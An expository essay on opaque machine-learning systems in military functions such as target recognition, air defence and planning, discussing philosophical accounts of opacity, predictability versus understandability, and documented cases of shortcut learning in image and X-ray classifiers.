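# Black-box AI in safety-critical military functions and the demand for intelligible reasons

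## Learned systems in military use and the demand for intelligible reasons

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone footage, fly aircraft, propose targets and draft plans. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. This is harder to accept in a safety-critical function, where a failure can kill people or destroy what they depend on, than in software that recommends films. States, lawyers and engineers have argued for years over how much understanding to insist on. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) expressed the common demand that AI "should do what we expect it to do" and that "it must do so for intelligible reasons".

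It would be odd to demand intelligible reasons from most older software, because the reasons for its outputs can be read in its code. The demand makes sense only because of how engineers now build military AI systems.

### From written rules to learned models

A programmer could try to write by hand a program that labels photographs of vehicles as military or civilian. One rule might output "military" if the vehicle has tracks and a turret, and another might output "civilian" if it has rows of passenger windows. Anyone who reads code could check and dispute these rules. But a digital photograph is a grid of brightness values, and nobody knows how to describe, in those values, what a turret looks like from every angle, in rain, and half hidden by a wall.

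Machine learning replaces the written rules with a model, a mathematical function, fitted to data, that turns an input into an output. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and engineers do not choose their values. They collect examples, say 20,000 photographs that people have already labelled, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs agree with the labels. This adjustment is training. In the simplest such model, each pixel's brightness $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the model adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

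$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A value of $p$ near 1 means "military", a value near 0 "civilian". The weights and the constant $b$ are the parameters.

A neural network stacks many such sums in layers. Each unit computes its own weighted total and passes it through a simple curve, and the results become the next layer's inputs. A small grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000 inputs. One layer of 500 units then needs 5,000,500 parameters, and a final unit that combines their outputs into $p$ adds 501. This is a small network, and large ones have billions of parameters.

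Training starts with random parameter values. Suppose the first photograph shows a tank and the network outputs 0.3. A formula converts the error into a penalty. For an image labelled "military", a common choice is $-\ln p$, which gives 1.20 here but only 0.11 for an output of 0.9. The algorithm then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each of the five million parameters would lower the penalty. It moves them all slightly in those directions, takes the next photographs and repeats the process many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule about turrets. An engineer can print out every parameter afterwards and still be unable to say why the network classified a particular lorry as military. Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, describe this as the black-box problem and find it worst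 in deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers.

The output $p$ is also the classifier's confidence score. Engineers can read a score of 0.94 as a 94 per cent chance of being right only if they have counted and found that 94 in 100 vehicles with that score are military. This classifier also cannot answer "neither", so it will output a number between 0 and 1 even for a photograph of a cow, and that number may be high.

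Engineers measure the classifier's accuracy on a test set of labelled photographs that were not used in training. This separation matters because a model with millions of parameters can come close to memorising its training examples, and Unal and Richard insist on it. If the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, its accuracy is 95 per cent.

A classifier can be highly accurate and still be wrong about most of the vehicles it labels military. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time on both military and civilian vehicles, and a drone films a district with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. The classifier will correctly label 95 of the 100. It will also label 495 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or 5 per cent, as military. So about 84 per cent of the 590 vehicles labelled military are civilian.

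A model's measured accuracy also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data they trained and tested it on. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR policy study (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a system that passes its tests for the desert and is then used in snow. Such shifts are likely in war because armies gather much of their data in peacetime and enemies have good reason to cover, paint or disguise their vehicles. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate.

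Engineers have two broad ways to get reasons out of a learned system. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. A model for classifying vehicles might be a scorecard of five measured features, each worth a fixed number of points towards "military".

A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the black box. For the vehicle classifier, it might be a copy of the photograph with the pixels that most affected the score marked in red.

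### Safety-critical functions and the cost of error

Much military AI has no direct connection to weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues list supply planning, maintenance forecasts and recruitment among its uses, and a mistake there will more often waste time or money than kill anyone. In the five functions below, a single wrong output can do far more harm.

The vehicle classifier is an example of the first of them, target recognition. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017, applies the same kind of technique to drone video. A tank mislabelled as civilian stays free to fire, and passengers may die if their bus is mislabelled as military. Errors about people can come from the training data without anyone noticing. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a system that treats armed men as a threat in a region where carrying a weapon is customary, and another that takes a civilian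 man for a combatant because most combatants in its data were men. The danger is greatest in autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, because nobody checks the label before the strike. According to activists in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, drones that can strike independently are already in use in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

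In air and missile defence, operators may have only seconds to act. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile without a human command for each engagement. Weapons of this generation mostly run on written rules, and *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why their operators can keep control of them. The operator is present, knows roughly where the weapon will fire, and knows what can trigger it because the target profile, a munition in the sky, is fixed and simple. Even so, in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as a hostile missile, the crew fired, and both airmen died. The opposite error, failing to recognise a missile, lets it through. A learned classifier in the same role might distinguish more kinds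 of object, but the operator would no longer have a short list of what could trigger the weapon.

Learned software can also fly aircraft. In 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning programs control the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock combat against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. A wrong output in navigation or flight control can cause a crash or collision, or send an aircraft across a border by mistake. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that militaries most want this kind of autonomy where an enemy jams communications. In those conditions, no remote operator can correct the error.

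A decision-support system advises a person but does not itself apply force. The best-known case in targeting is Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel"). Press reports in late 2023 described its wide use to identify targets in Gaza, and Israeli officials credited it with raising the number of sites they could target far above an earlier 50 a year, according to *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), an article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of armed conflict at West Point. If the software wrongly identifies a family's house as a command post, the strike goes ahead unless somebody catches the mistake, and people have less time to check each target as the software proposes more of them. Some faults come to light only in the output, when the damage may already be irreversible, according to *Managing Expectations*, from the Indian think tank ORF.

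The newest of the five is planning with language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of writing to produce text. In 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, one such planning tool, for American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Language models can produce fluent but false text, so a plan may send a column across a bridge that no longer stands. Unal and Richard fear that AI will shorten the time leaders have to decide, and that a response to a false alarm could accidentally escalate a crisis. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making.

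### Two requirements in one sentence

Holland Michel's sentence joins two requirements that people often confuse. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. Understandability, or intelligibility, is how well a person can explain why the system does it. A system can have one without the other. An officer who has watched the vehicle classifier label thousands of convoys may be able to predict its output on the next one without knowing what produces it. Anyone can understand the rule "fire at whatever approaches faster than 300 metres per second", but nobody can predict what a weapon following that rule will fire at tonight without knowing what will fly past.

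Predictability and understandability differ from reliability, which is how often a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions. A classifier that labels every vehicle civilian is perfectly predictable and very easy to understand, but it mislabels every tank.

The case for requiring reasons as well as good test results begins with the risk that a model gives right answers by accident. Suppose most of the military vehicles in the training photographs stood on mud and most of the civilian ones on asphalt. A model that in effect sorted photographs by the ground under the vehicles could score 95 per cent on test photographs from the same collection, then label a farmer's tractor in a muddy field as military. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* raises the legal question of whether acceptable answers in tests justify using a system in operations when nobody can rule out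 that it reaches them for the wrong reasons. Reasons also matter after a strike, because states have a duty to investigate alleged violations of the law of war, and Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that opacity can hinder those investigations.

The demand for intelligible systems has wide support. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Parties to it have described operators' understanding of a weapon's characteristics as key to sound judgement and lawful use, according to Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states in November 2026 to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 argues that users who do not understand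 a system well enough lose predictability, and with it meaningful control. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules at the same Geneva meeting, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but a government can reject a treaty and still want its own weapons to be predictable and intelligible.

Other doubts concern the demand itself. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of its 2020 study, acknowledged "significant ambiguity" over what predictability and understandability mean for an intelligent system, and said it was unclear how to measure or enforce a threshold for them. A year later, Spazian and colleagues went further and found both qualities hard to achieve, because they regard autonomous weapons as inherently unpredictable and uninterpretable and because war is complex and constantly changing. They still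 thought that limited autonomy could be feasible and lawful for specific tasks under specific conditions. Some specialists in human-machine teams accept the need for predictability but question the need for understandability. In their view, explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or trace its faults, while a soldier working beside the machine needs to foresee what it will do and respond in time, which does not require a full account of why it does it.

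## What makes a system a black box

People call a system a black box when its users cannot explain what it does, whether or not anyone else can. Most sailors who serve beside a Phalanx gun could not say which lines of its software made it fire, but the programmers who wrote those lines could. With a large neural network, even the engineers who trained it cannot say why it labelled a particular lorry as military. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

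### Opaque to whom, and about what

Opacity is the property that makes a system a black box. Many philosophers who write about it start from a definition by Paul Humphreys, who was studying computer simulations in science. According to Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning roughly the steps that bear on whether to accept the result. If $R(P)$ is the set of those elements for a process $P$, then

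$$P \text{ is opaque to } X \text{ at time } t \iff X \text{ does not know, at } t, \text{ every } e \in R(P).$$

The process is *essentially* opaque to $X$ if $X$'s nature makes it impossible to know them all. The small vehicle classifier described earlier performs 5,000,500 multiplications to label a single photograph. A person who did one each second would need 58 days without a break.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds two gaps in this definition. It is unclear whether knowing an element means knowing that it exists, what it does or that its result is correct, and it is unclear which elements are relevant. If the classifier's elements are broad steps, such as taking in the photograph, computing the layer and putting out the score, an engineer knows all of them and the network is not opaque. If they are the five million multiplications, nobody can know them all, but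 hardly any of them matters on its own.

Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018 that a process is opaque when a person cannot survey every step of its justification. Beisbart takes this to mean that nobody can check by hand whether the computation is correct. The proposal suits a simulation, which can solve its equations rightly or wrongly, but it fits a trained classifier poorly, because the classifier can do every multiplication correctly and still label a bus as a tank. Beisbart instead defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, which fits a classifier better. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also defends the view that opacity comes in degrees.

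Opacity depends on the question as well as the person. An engineer may know exactly how a network multiplies and adds but have no idea what in the photograph led to its output. Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask "why?" about an automated decision usually want a justification in terms of reasons as well as a causal story. Beisbart worries that if relevance depended on a person's interests, nothing would be opaque to someone who did not care about the details. In armed forces, people's duties determine what is relevant, whether or not they are curious. A crew has to judge whether to trust a warning, an investigator has to establish why a weapon fired, and an engineer has to find out what will cause the next error.

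Whether a system is a black box also depends on how much time people have to understand it. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines a process as opaque if the responsible person cannot follow its steps soon enough to use them. The philosopher Kathleen Creel rejects speed as a test in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. An investigator can do the same, but a crew with ten seconds to decide has no time to, so the same software can be opaque to the crew during an attack and transparent to the investigator a month later.

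### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of learned models. According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, Burrell never defines opacity, and her account of learned models is a variant of Humphreys's idea. Her division is still useful because each source prevents different people from understanding a system.

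When a system is opaque because of secrecy, somebody could explain its output but chooses not to. Müller calls this "shallow opacity". His examples include a bank that will not say why it refused a credit card and the output "target identified and engaged". *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that companies now deliberately cultivate secrecy because closed models give them a competitive advantage, and that governments do so because they regard training data and model weights as security matters. Armies have a particularly good reason for secrecy, because an enemy who learns which features a classifier relies on can disguise vehicles accordingly.

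When an officer receives the full source code of a targeting program but cannot read it, the problem is the officer's lack of skill. A colleague who can read it does not have this problem.

The remaining source of opacity affects even skilled people with full access, and it comes partly from a model's scale and partly from the form of what it learns. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper on military AI, Wood and Rebera (2026) note that a competent engineer may be unable to understand a model because it has so many weights and connections, and that developers may retrain it within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. Training searches for whatever numbers lower the penalty, and those numbers need not match anything that people have a word for. One unit in the vehicle classifier might respond to a mixture of dark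 lower edges, a grainy texture and brightness in the top left corner. Burrell describes this as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and "human-scale reasoning".

### Opacity in practice and in principle

A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it but lack the time, skill or access. It is opaque in principle when no human could understand it. Wood and Rebera place virtually all systems trained on large datasets in both categories. They give three reasons for opacity in principle: people may not yet know the underlying mathematics or natural laws, they may be unable to identify what a network's layers mean, and a system may rewrite its own program while running.

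Not all of these reasons show that understanding is impossible. Research can discover unknown laws, and a complete log can preserve a program that changes in use. Working out what the layers mean is harder, but researchers are actively studying network internals, and nobody has shown that they must fail.

Whether a system is opaque also depends on what a person wants to know about it. A language model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each fragment of a word it produces. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,200 years per fragment, so no one will ever follow the computation step by step. In this sense the model is opaque in principle. It is an open question whether a person could grasp a shorter, accurate account of why the model produced one sentence and not another. Humphreys thinks philosophers should attend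 to what people can do in practice. A commander has even more reason to do so, because an explanation that scientists may find years from now cannot help with a decision about a target tonight.

Müller makes the stronger claim that no expert could remove one kind of opacity. He distinguishes shallow opacity, which affects the users and subjects of a system, from "standard" opacity, which also affects experts, and "deep" opacity, in which experts cannot possibly know the answer. He bases his argument for deep opacity on privacy. A government may publish a dataset without names, after careful checks, and somebody may later identify the people in it by inventing a new method or combining it with other data. Nobody can list in advance everything future methods will reveal. Armies met this problem in 2018, when analysts noticed that a map of exercise routes, which the fitness company Strava had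 published without users' names, traced the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan.

The argument is convincing for open-ended questions such as "what could anyone ever learn from this data?" But it does not show that nobody can discover why a classifier gave a particular label to a particular lorry, because that question concerns a single past computation with a known input and fixed weights.

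### The algorithm, the code and the run

People can also be ignorant of a program at different levels. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowing the algorithm, the abstract procedure the program carries out. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries out that procedure. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware with particular data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

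Even when software is written by hand, people can reach a point where they no longer know what algorithm it follows, as has happened with climate models. Scientists build these models over many years from separate models of the oceans, the ice and the atmosphere, and add "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory. A programmer may read every line and still be unable to describe the procedure the whole program follows.

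Creel's example of ignorance about the code comes from cosmology. Scientists used two standard software packages to compute the same quantity, compared the results and found coding errors unknown to their field. Her example at the level of the run is a telescope hanging from a high-altitude balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory. Reading the code would not reveal such an error. Similarly, an investigator of a mistaken strike cannot reconstruct what happened from published code if the unit did not save the sensor data and the software version.

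Creel counts neural networks as functionally opaque. An engineer who has the weights and the photograph can trace the response of every unit and so knows how the code produced the score. The engineer may also understand the training algorithm perfectly, but does not know what procedure the trained weights carry out, the counterpart of a rule such as "look for a turret".

### Three senses of a transparent model

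*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), an influential machine learning paper, distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. A neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has only 11 parameters, so anyone with a calculator can work through it in minutes. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

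A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the vehicle longer than seven metres?", and each path ends in a leaf that gives the output. A full tree that asks 20 questions on every path has 1,048,576 leaves. A person can follow one vehicle through it in a minute but could not read the whole tree in a month. For this reason, Creel objects to treating one traceable path as proof that a model is transparent. An operator needs only one path to see why a particular vehicle received its label, but an engineer who wants to know how the tree will treat other vehicles needs all of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

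A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A tree can keep this property even when it grows too large for a person to simulate. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) describes trees in which each question concerns a single understandable quantity and the leaves hold simple weighted sums. But Lipton warns that readable parts can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who saw a positive weight could wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

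*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee helps engineers who must retrain a model in the field, but it does not help an operator understand why the model picked out a particular bus.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats these senses as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not hold under Lipton's definitions. Suppose a contractor supplies a small decision tree but replaces the input names with codes, so that the first question is "is feature 7 above 0.3?" An analyst can work through the tree by hand without knowing what feature 7 measures.

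### Six hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to six cases. Its last column shows whether the person would get an answer from disclosure (access to code, weights, data or records) or from training (here, teaching people).

| Case | Who finds it opaque | About what | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with ten leaves | People whose vehicles it classifies, if the army keeps it secret | Which rules it applies to them | Disclosure |
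| Linear model with 10,000 pixels as inputs | Everyone, including its engineers | Which recognisable features of a vehicle produced the score | Neither |
| Neural network with public weights | Everyone, including its engineers | Why it gave this label | Neither |
| Hand-written air-defence software | Its crew, and perhaps the engineers who maintain it | Why it classified an aircraft as hostile | Training and disclosure for the crew |
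| Commercial language model behind a classified interface | Officers, military engineers and the company's engineers | What went into the run, and why this plan came out | Disclosure for the run, neither for the reasons |
| Human expert | Everyone, including the expert | What in the brain produced the judgement | Neither |

The ten-leaf tree contains only nine questions, and if they concern features such as length and speed, it is transparent in every way that matters to an operator. But an analyst may wonder why the tree uses a threshold of seven metres and not six. The threshold came from the training data, so publishing the tree without the data does not explain the choice.

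Like the simplest classifier described earlier, the linear model has one weight for each pixel of a photograph. Its form is easy to understand, and a person could do its 10,000 multiplications in under three hours. An engineer can also calculate exactly how much each pixel added to the total, which cannot be done as directly for a network with hidden layers. But an officer would not recognise "pixel 4,017 was rather dark" as a reason. The choice of inputs is as much an obstacle here as their number, because if the inputs were 10,000 named quantities instead, the officer could read off the largest contributions, subject to Lipton's warning about the weights.

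Air-defence software may be hard to understand even when people wrote it by hand, without machine learning. Wood and Rebera regard systems built from explicit rules as generally transparent. Creel's account of kludges gives reason to doubt this, since a program that has been patched for thirty years may puzzle the people who maintain it. For the crew, the rules may be secret, too technical, or too numerous to consider in the seconds available, as in the American Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003. Engineers could teach the crew the main rules and have the screen show which one applied, because people wrote the rules in terms such as speed, height and heading.

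Language models combine all of Burrell's sources of opacity. Suppose a company keeps its model's weights secret and an army runs the model on a classified network. The officer who asks for a plan cannot see the weights and may not see the hidden instructions that accompany the request. The army's engineers have the request and the plan but not the weights. The company's engineers have the weights but lack the clearance to see the request, so no single person has everything needed to reconstruct the run. Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can produce two different plans. Tran calls such outputs non-reproducible, although engineers can often repeat a run if they have saved the model version, the settings and the random numbers. A contract could require the company and the army to keep and share these records. The records would show exactly what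 happened, but not why the model sent a column over one bridge rather than another.

Lipton says that humans have none of his three forms of transparency. A sergeant who calls a tank a decoy cannot list the brain events behind that judgement, but colleagues can ask for the sergeant's reasons and test them. It is a separate dispute whether this weakens the case for demanding intelligible machines.

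### What disclosure and training can cure

Disclosure only removes opacity that comes from secrecy, and only for people who can use what they are shown. It need not be public, since a government can show a weapon's code to a cleared inspector without showing it to an enemy. Disclosure also reveals who selected the training photographs, who set the score at which the system raises an alarm, and who approved it for use. People made these choices and could have recorded them, so the opacity of the network does not justify hiding them.

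Training fixes a lack of skill when there is something to learn. A crew can learn a few dozen hand-written rules, and an analyst can learn to read a small decision tree. A course in neural networks is also useful, because students learn that a confidence score can be wrong and that a change of season can ruin a model's accuracy. But they still won't be able to explain why the model labelled a particular lorry as military, because their teachers don't know either.

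For the same reason, publishing a learned model's code or weights does not make it less opaque. The parameters of the small vehicle classifier would fill a file of about 20 megabytes. The engineers who trained it have always had that file, along with the code, the photographs and the training records, yet the network is still a black box to them. Publication can at most put outsiders in the engineers' position. As Tran observes, even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what caused a particular output.

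Publishing the weights is still useful because outsiders can then run the model on their own photographs, look for inputs that fool it and try out methods for explaining its outputs. Those methods produce knowledge that nobody had before, so no disclosure rule could have obtained it from the developer. The other way to deal with the problems of scale and form is to avoid them from the start, by building a model that is small enough for people to follow and uses inputs they understand.

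## Predictable behaviour and intelligible reasons

A decision tree with ten leaves is easy to follow but may still mislabel half the vehicles it classifies. Understandability does not guarantee reliability, and neither guarantees predictability.

For a long time, weapons engineers needed only the concept of reliability. An old gun either fired or jammed when somebody pulled the trigger, and counting the jams described its behaviour well enough. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a 2016 text from the think tank IEET, explains that a separate concept of predictability became necessary only as machines grew more autonomous. A machine that selects its own targets can work without fault and still do something its user did not foresee.

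All three qualities come in degrees, but the table marks each as yes or no to show that every combination is possible. "Predictable" here means the person who switches the system on can say what it will do on that occasion.

| Reliable | Predictable | Understandable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A warning light that comes on when 200 kilograms of fuel remain, on a flight with known fuel use |
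| Yes | Yes | No | A neural network that has labelled traffic on one road correctly for months, so that officers can foresee its labels but not explain them |
| Yes | No | Yes | An anti-personnel mine |
| Yes | No | No | A Go program that beats every human player with moves that experts neither foresee nor can explain |
| No | Yes | Yes | A bent gunsight that sends every shot a metre to the left |
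| No | Yes | No | A neural network that always mislabels buses in snow, as its crew knows, for reasons nobody has found |
| No | No | Yes | A radio with a loose connection, which a mechanic can explain although nobody can say when it will next cut out |
| No | No | No | A neural network whose labels become erratic after a move from desert to snow |

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that draws on a meeting of robotics experts, distinguishes two senses of predictability. The narrow sense is knowing the process by which a system works, which is close to what other writers call understandability. The broad sense is knowing the outcome of using the system. The report gives the example of a mine that explodes when anything above a certain weight presses on it. The soldier who lays the mine understands it completely,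 and a well-made mine works this way every time, but the soldier does not know who will step on it or when.

The same is true of a loitering anti-radar weapon, which circles until it detects a particular type of radar signal and then dives at the source. Its user knows the rule but not which radar the weapon will attack, where that radar will be, or whether civilians will be near it. Both weapons are unpredictable because their surroundings are unpredictable. According to the ICRC, this kind of unpredictability gave anti-personnel mines their indiscriminate effects and led to the 1997 treaty that banned them. Mines are easy to understand, so an intelligible mechanism is not enough to make a weapon acceptable.

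### Technical and operational predictability

Holland Michel divides predictability slightly differently. *Technical* predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in tests, in earlier uses or on its training data. *Operational* predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions on a mission. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels. It may fly and map as well as it did in tests, but its operators cannot say which way it will turn at a junction nobody has seen. Every autonomous system has some operational unpredictability, because people use such systems in situations they do not know in detail.

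The ICRC notes that predictability and reliability depend not only on the machine but also on its environment, how it interacts with that environment and the complexity of its task. Both are easier to ensure for an aircraft's autopilot than for a self-driving car, partly because airspace is less complex than a street. Spazian and colleagues add that predictability also depends on the user's capacity to understand the system. They warn that hidden interactions between the parts of one system, or between the members of a swarm, can produce unintended effects. A claim that a weapon is predictable is therefore of little use unless it specifies where, for how long and to whom.

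Operational and technical unpredictability also need different remedies. A commander can reduce operational unpredictability by learning more about the surroundings or by restricting them. For example, a weapon active for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea can encounter very few things. But this restriction does not show whether the weapon's classifier still works as well as it did in tests, which is a question of technical predictability.

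The answer matters most for autonomous weapons, where nobody checks how the system has classified a target before it strikes. Wood and Rebera warn that an opaque system's mistakes can then lead to attacks that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

### The argument from reasons to untested conditions

The main argument for demanding intelligible reasons concerns technical predictability, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

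1. Tests sample conditions that the testers know about and can reproduce.
2. War brings other conditions.
3. A model can succeed in tests for reasons that fail under other conditions.
4. So a model's reasons are evidence about how it will behave in untested conditions, and its test scores do not supply that evidence.

Hardly anyone disputes that tests only sample a system's possible behaviour. According to the ICRC, testers cannot try every input or know what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has $256^{10{,}000}$ possible forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Almost all would look like noise, but nobody can list the ones that would not.

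There is also little dispute that distribution shift is likely in war, for the reasons given earlier. When UNIDIR presented its 2021 study of data problems, it warned that autonomous systems will not always perform in real use as they did in tests.

The premise about reasons needs more support. An example with invented numbers, based on the earlier model that sorted vehicles by the ground under them, shows how much a test can miss. Engineers test two models on 500 photographs of military vehicles and 500 of civilian ones. The army photographed most of its own vehicles on exercise in the woods, so 475 of the military vehicles (95 per cent) have woodland behind them, compared with only 25 of the civilian ones (5 per cent). One model has learned to respond only to the background and labels a vehicle military whenever there are trees behind it. The other responds to the vehicle's shape and is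 right 92 per cent of the time, whatever the background.

| Photographs | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| 950 with the usual background for the type of vehicle | 950 right | 874 right |
| 50 with the unusual background | 0 right | 46 right |
| All 1,000 in the test | 95% right | 92% right |
| A forest road with 990 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones | 1% right | About 92% right, if the shapes stay visible |

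An army that compared only the overall scores would buy the background model. On the forest road, that model labels all 990 civilian vehicles as military. The shape model mislabels about 79 of them, far more than the roughly nine real military vehicles it will find. But only the shape model is about as accurate there as the army would expect from the test.

An engineer who knew that the first model responded only to trees, and that civilians drive through forests in the area where the army meant to use it, could have foreseen this without any photographs of the forest road. Knowing a model's reasons lets someone predict its behaviour in new conditions only if they also know what those conditions are.

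Discovering that a model relies on a bad reason is more informative than discovering that it relies on a good one. If a tank-recognition model relies on trees, the engineer knows where it will fail, whereas learning that it relies on shape rules out only that failure. Branches can still hide a vehicle's outline, and an enemy can mount a plywood turret on a lorry. These conclusions also assume that the engineer has found the model's real reasons, which is difficult.

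### Shortcuts in photographs, X-rays and patient records

Researchers call a cue like the woodland a shortcut. It predicts the label in the data at hand but isn't reliably connected to what people want the model to recognise. The most popular example is a story in which researchers train a neural network to spot tanks in photographs and find that it has learned to detect the time of day or some other irrelevant feature. The story has no confirmed source. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen investigated its origins in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. Better documented cases come from outside the military.

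*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the unconscious movements of the people around it. The paper examined two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image by statistics about its small patches, and the other was a deep neural network. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as cars, trains and horses.

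The researchers then produced heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to each output. For pictures of horses, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The older classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a small line of text naming the picture's source. To check this, the researchers cut out the tag, which greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but left the network's almost unchanged. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The ordinary test had not revealed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection and carried the same tags.

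The network had its own shortcut. It accepted only square images, so software padded the edges of the others, and for pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The network had come to use these borders as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed markedly when the researchers padded the pictures differently. They had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps of the whole collection into groups. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) provides tools for such searches and uses them to repeat the horse analysis.

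In medicine, the effect has been large enough to make a model look better at one hospital than at another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

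A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The researchers suspected that it was partly recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH, so the source of an X-ray was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from each of the two. Consistent with the researchers' suspicion, the pneumonia network did much worse within each hospital than on the mixture, with an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH's.

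Zech and colleagues also tested the suspicion. They assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent while changing how the cases were divided between the two. When both institutions had the same rate, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from the original institutions. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network improved on new X-rays from those institutions but not on those from Indiana.

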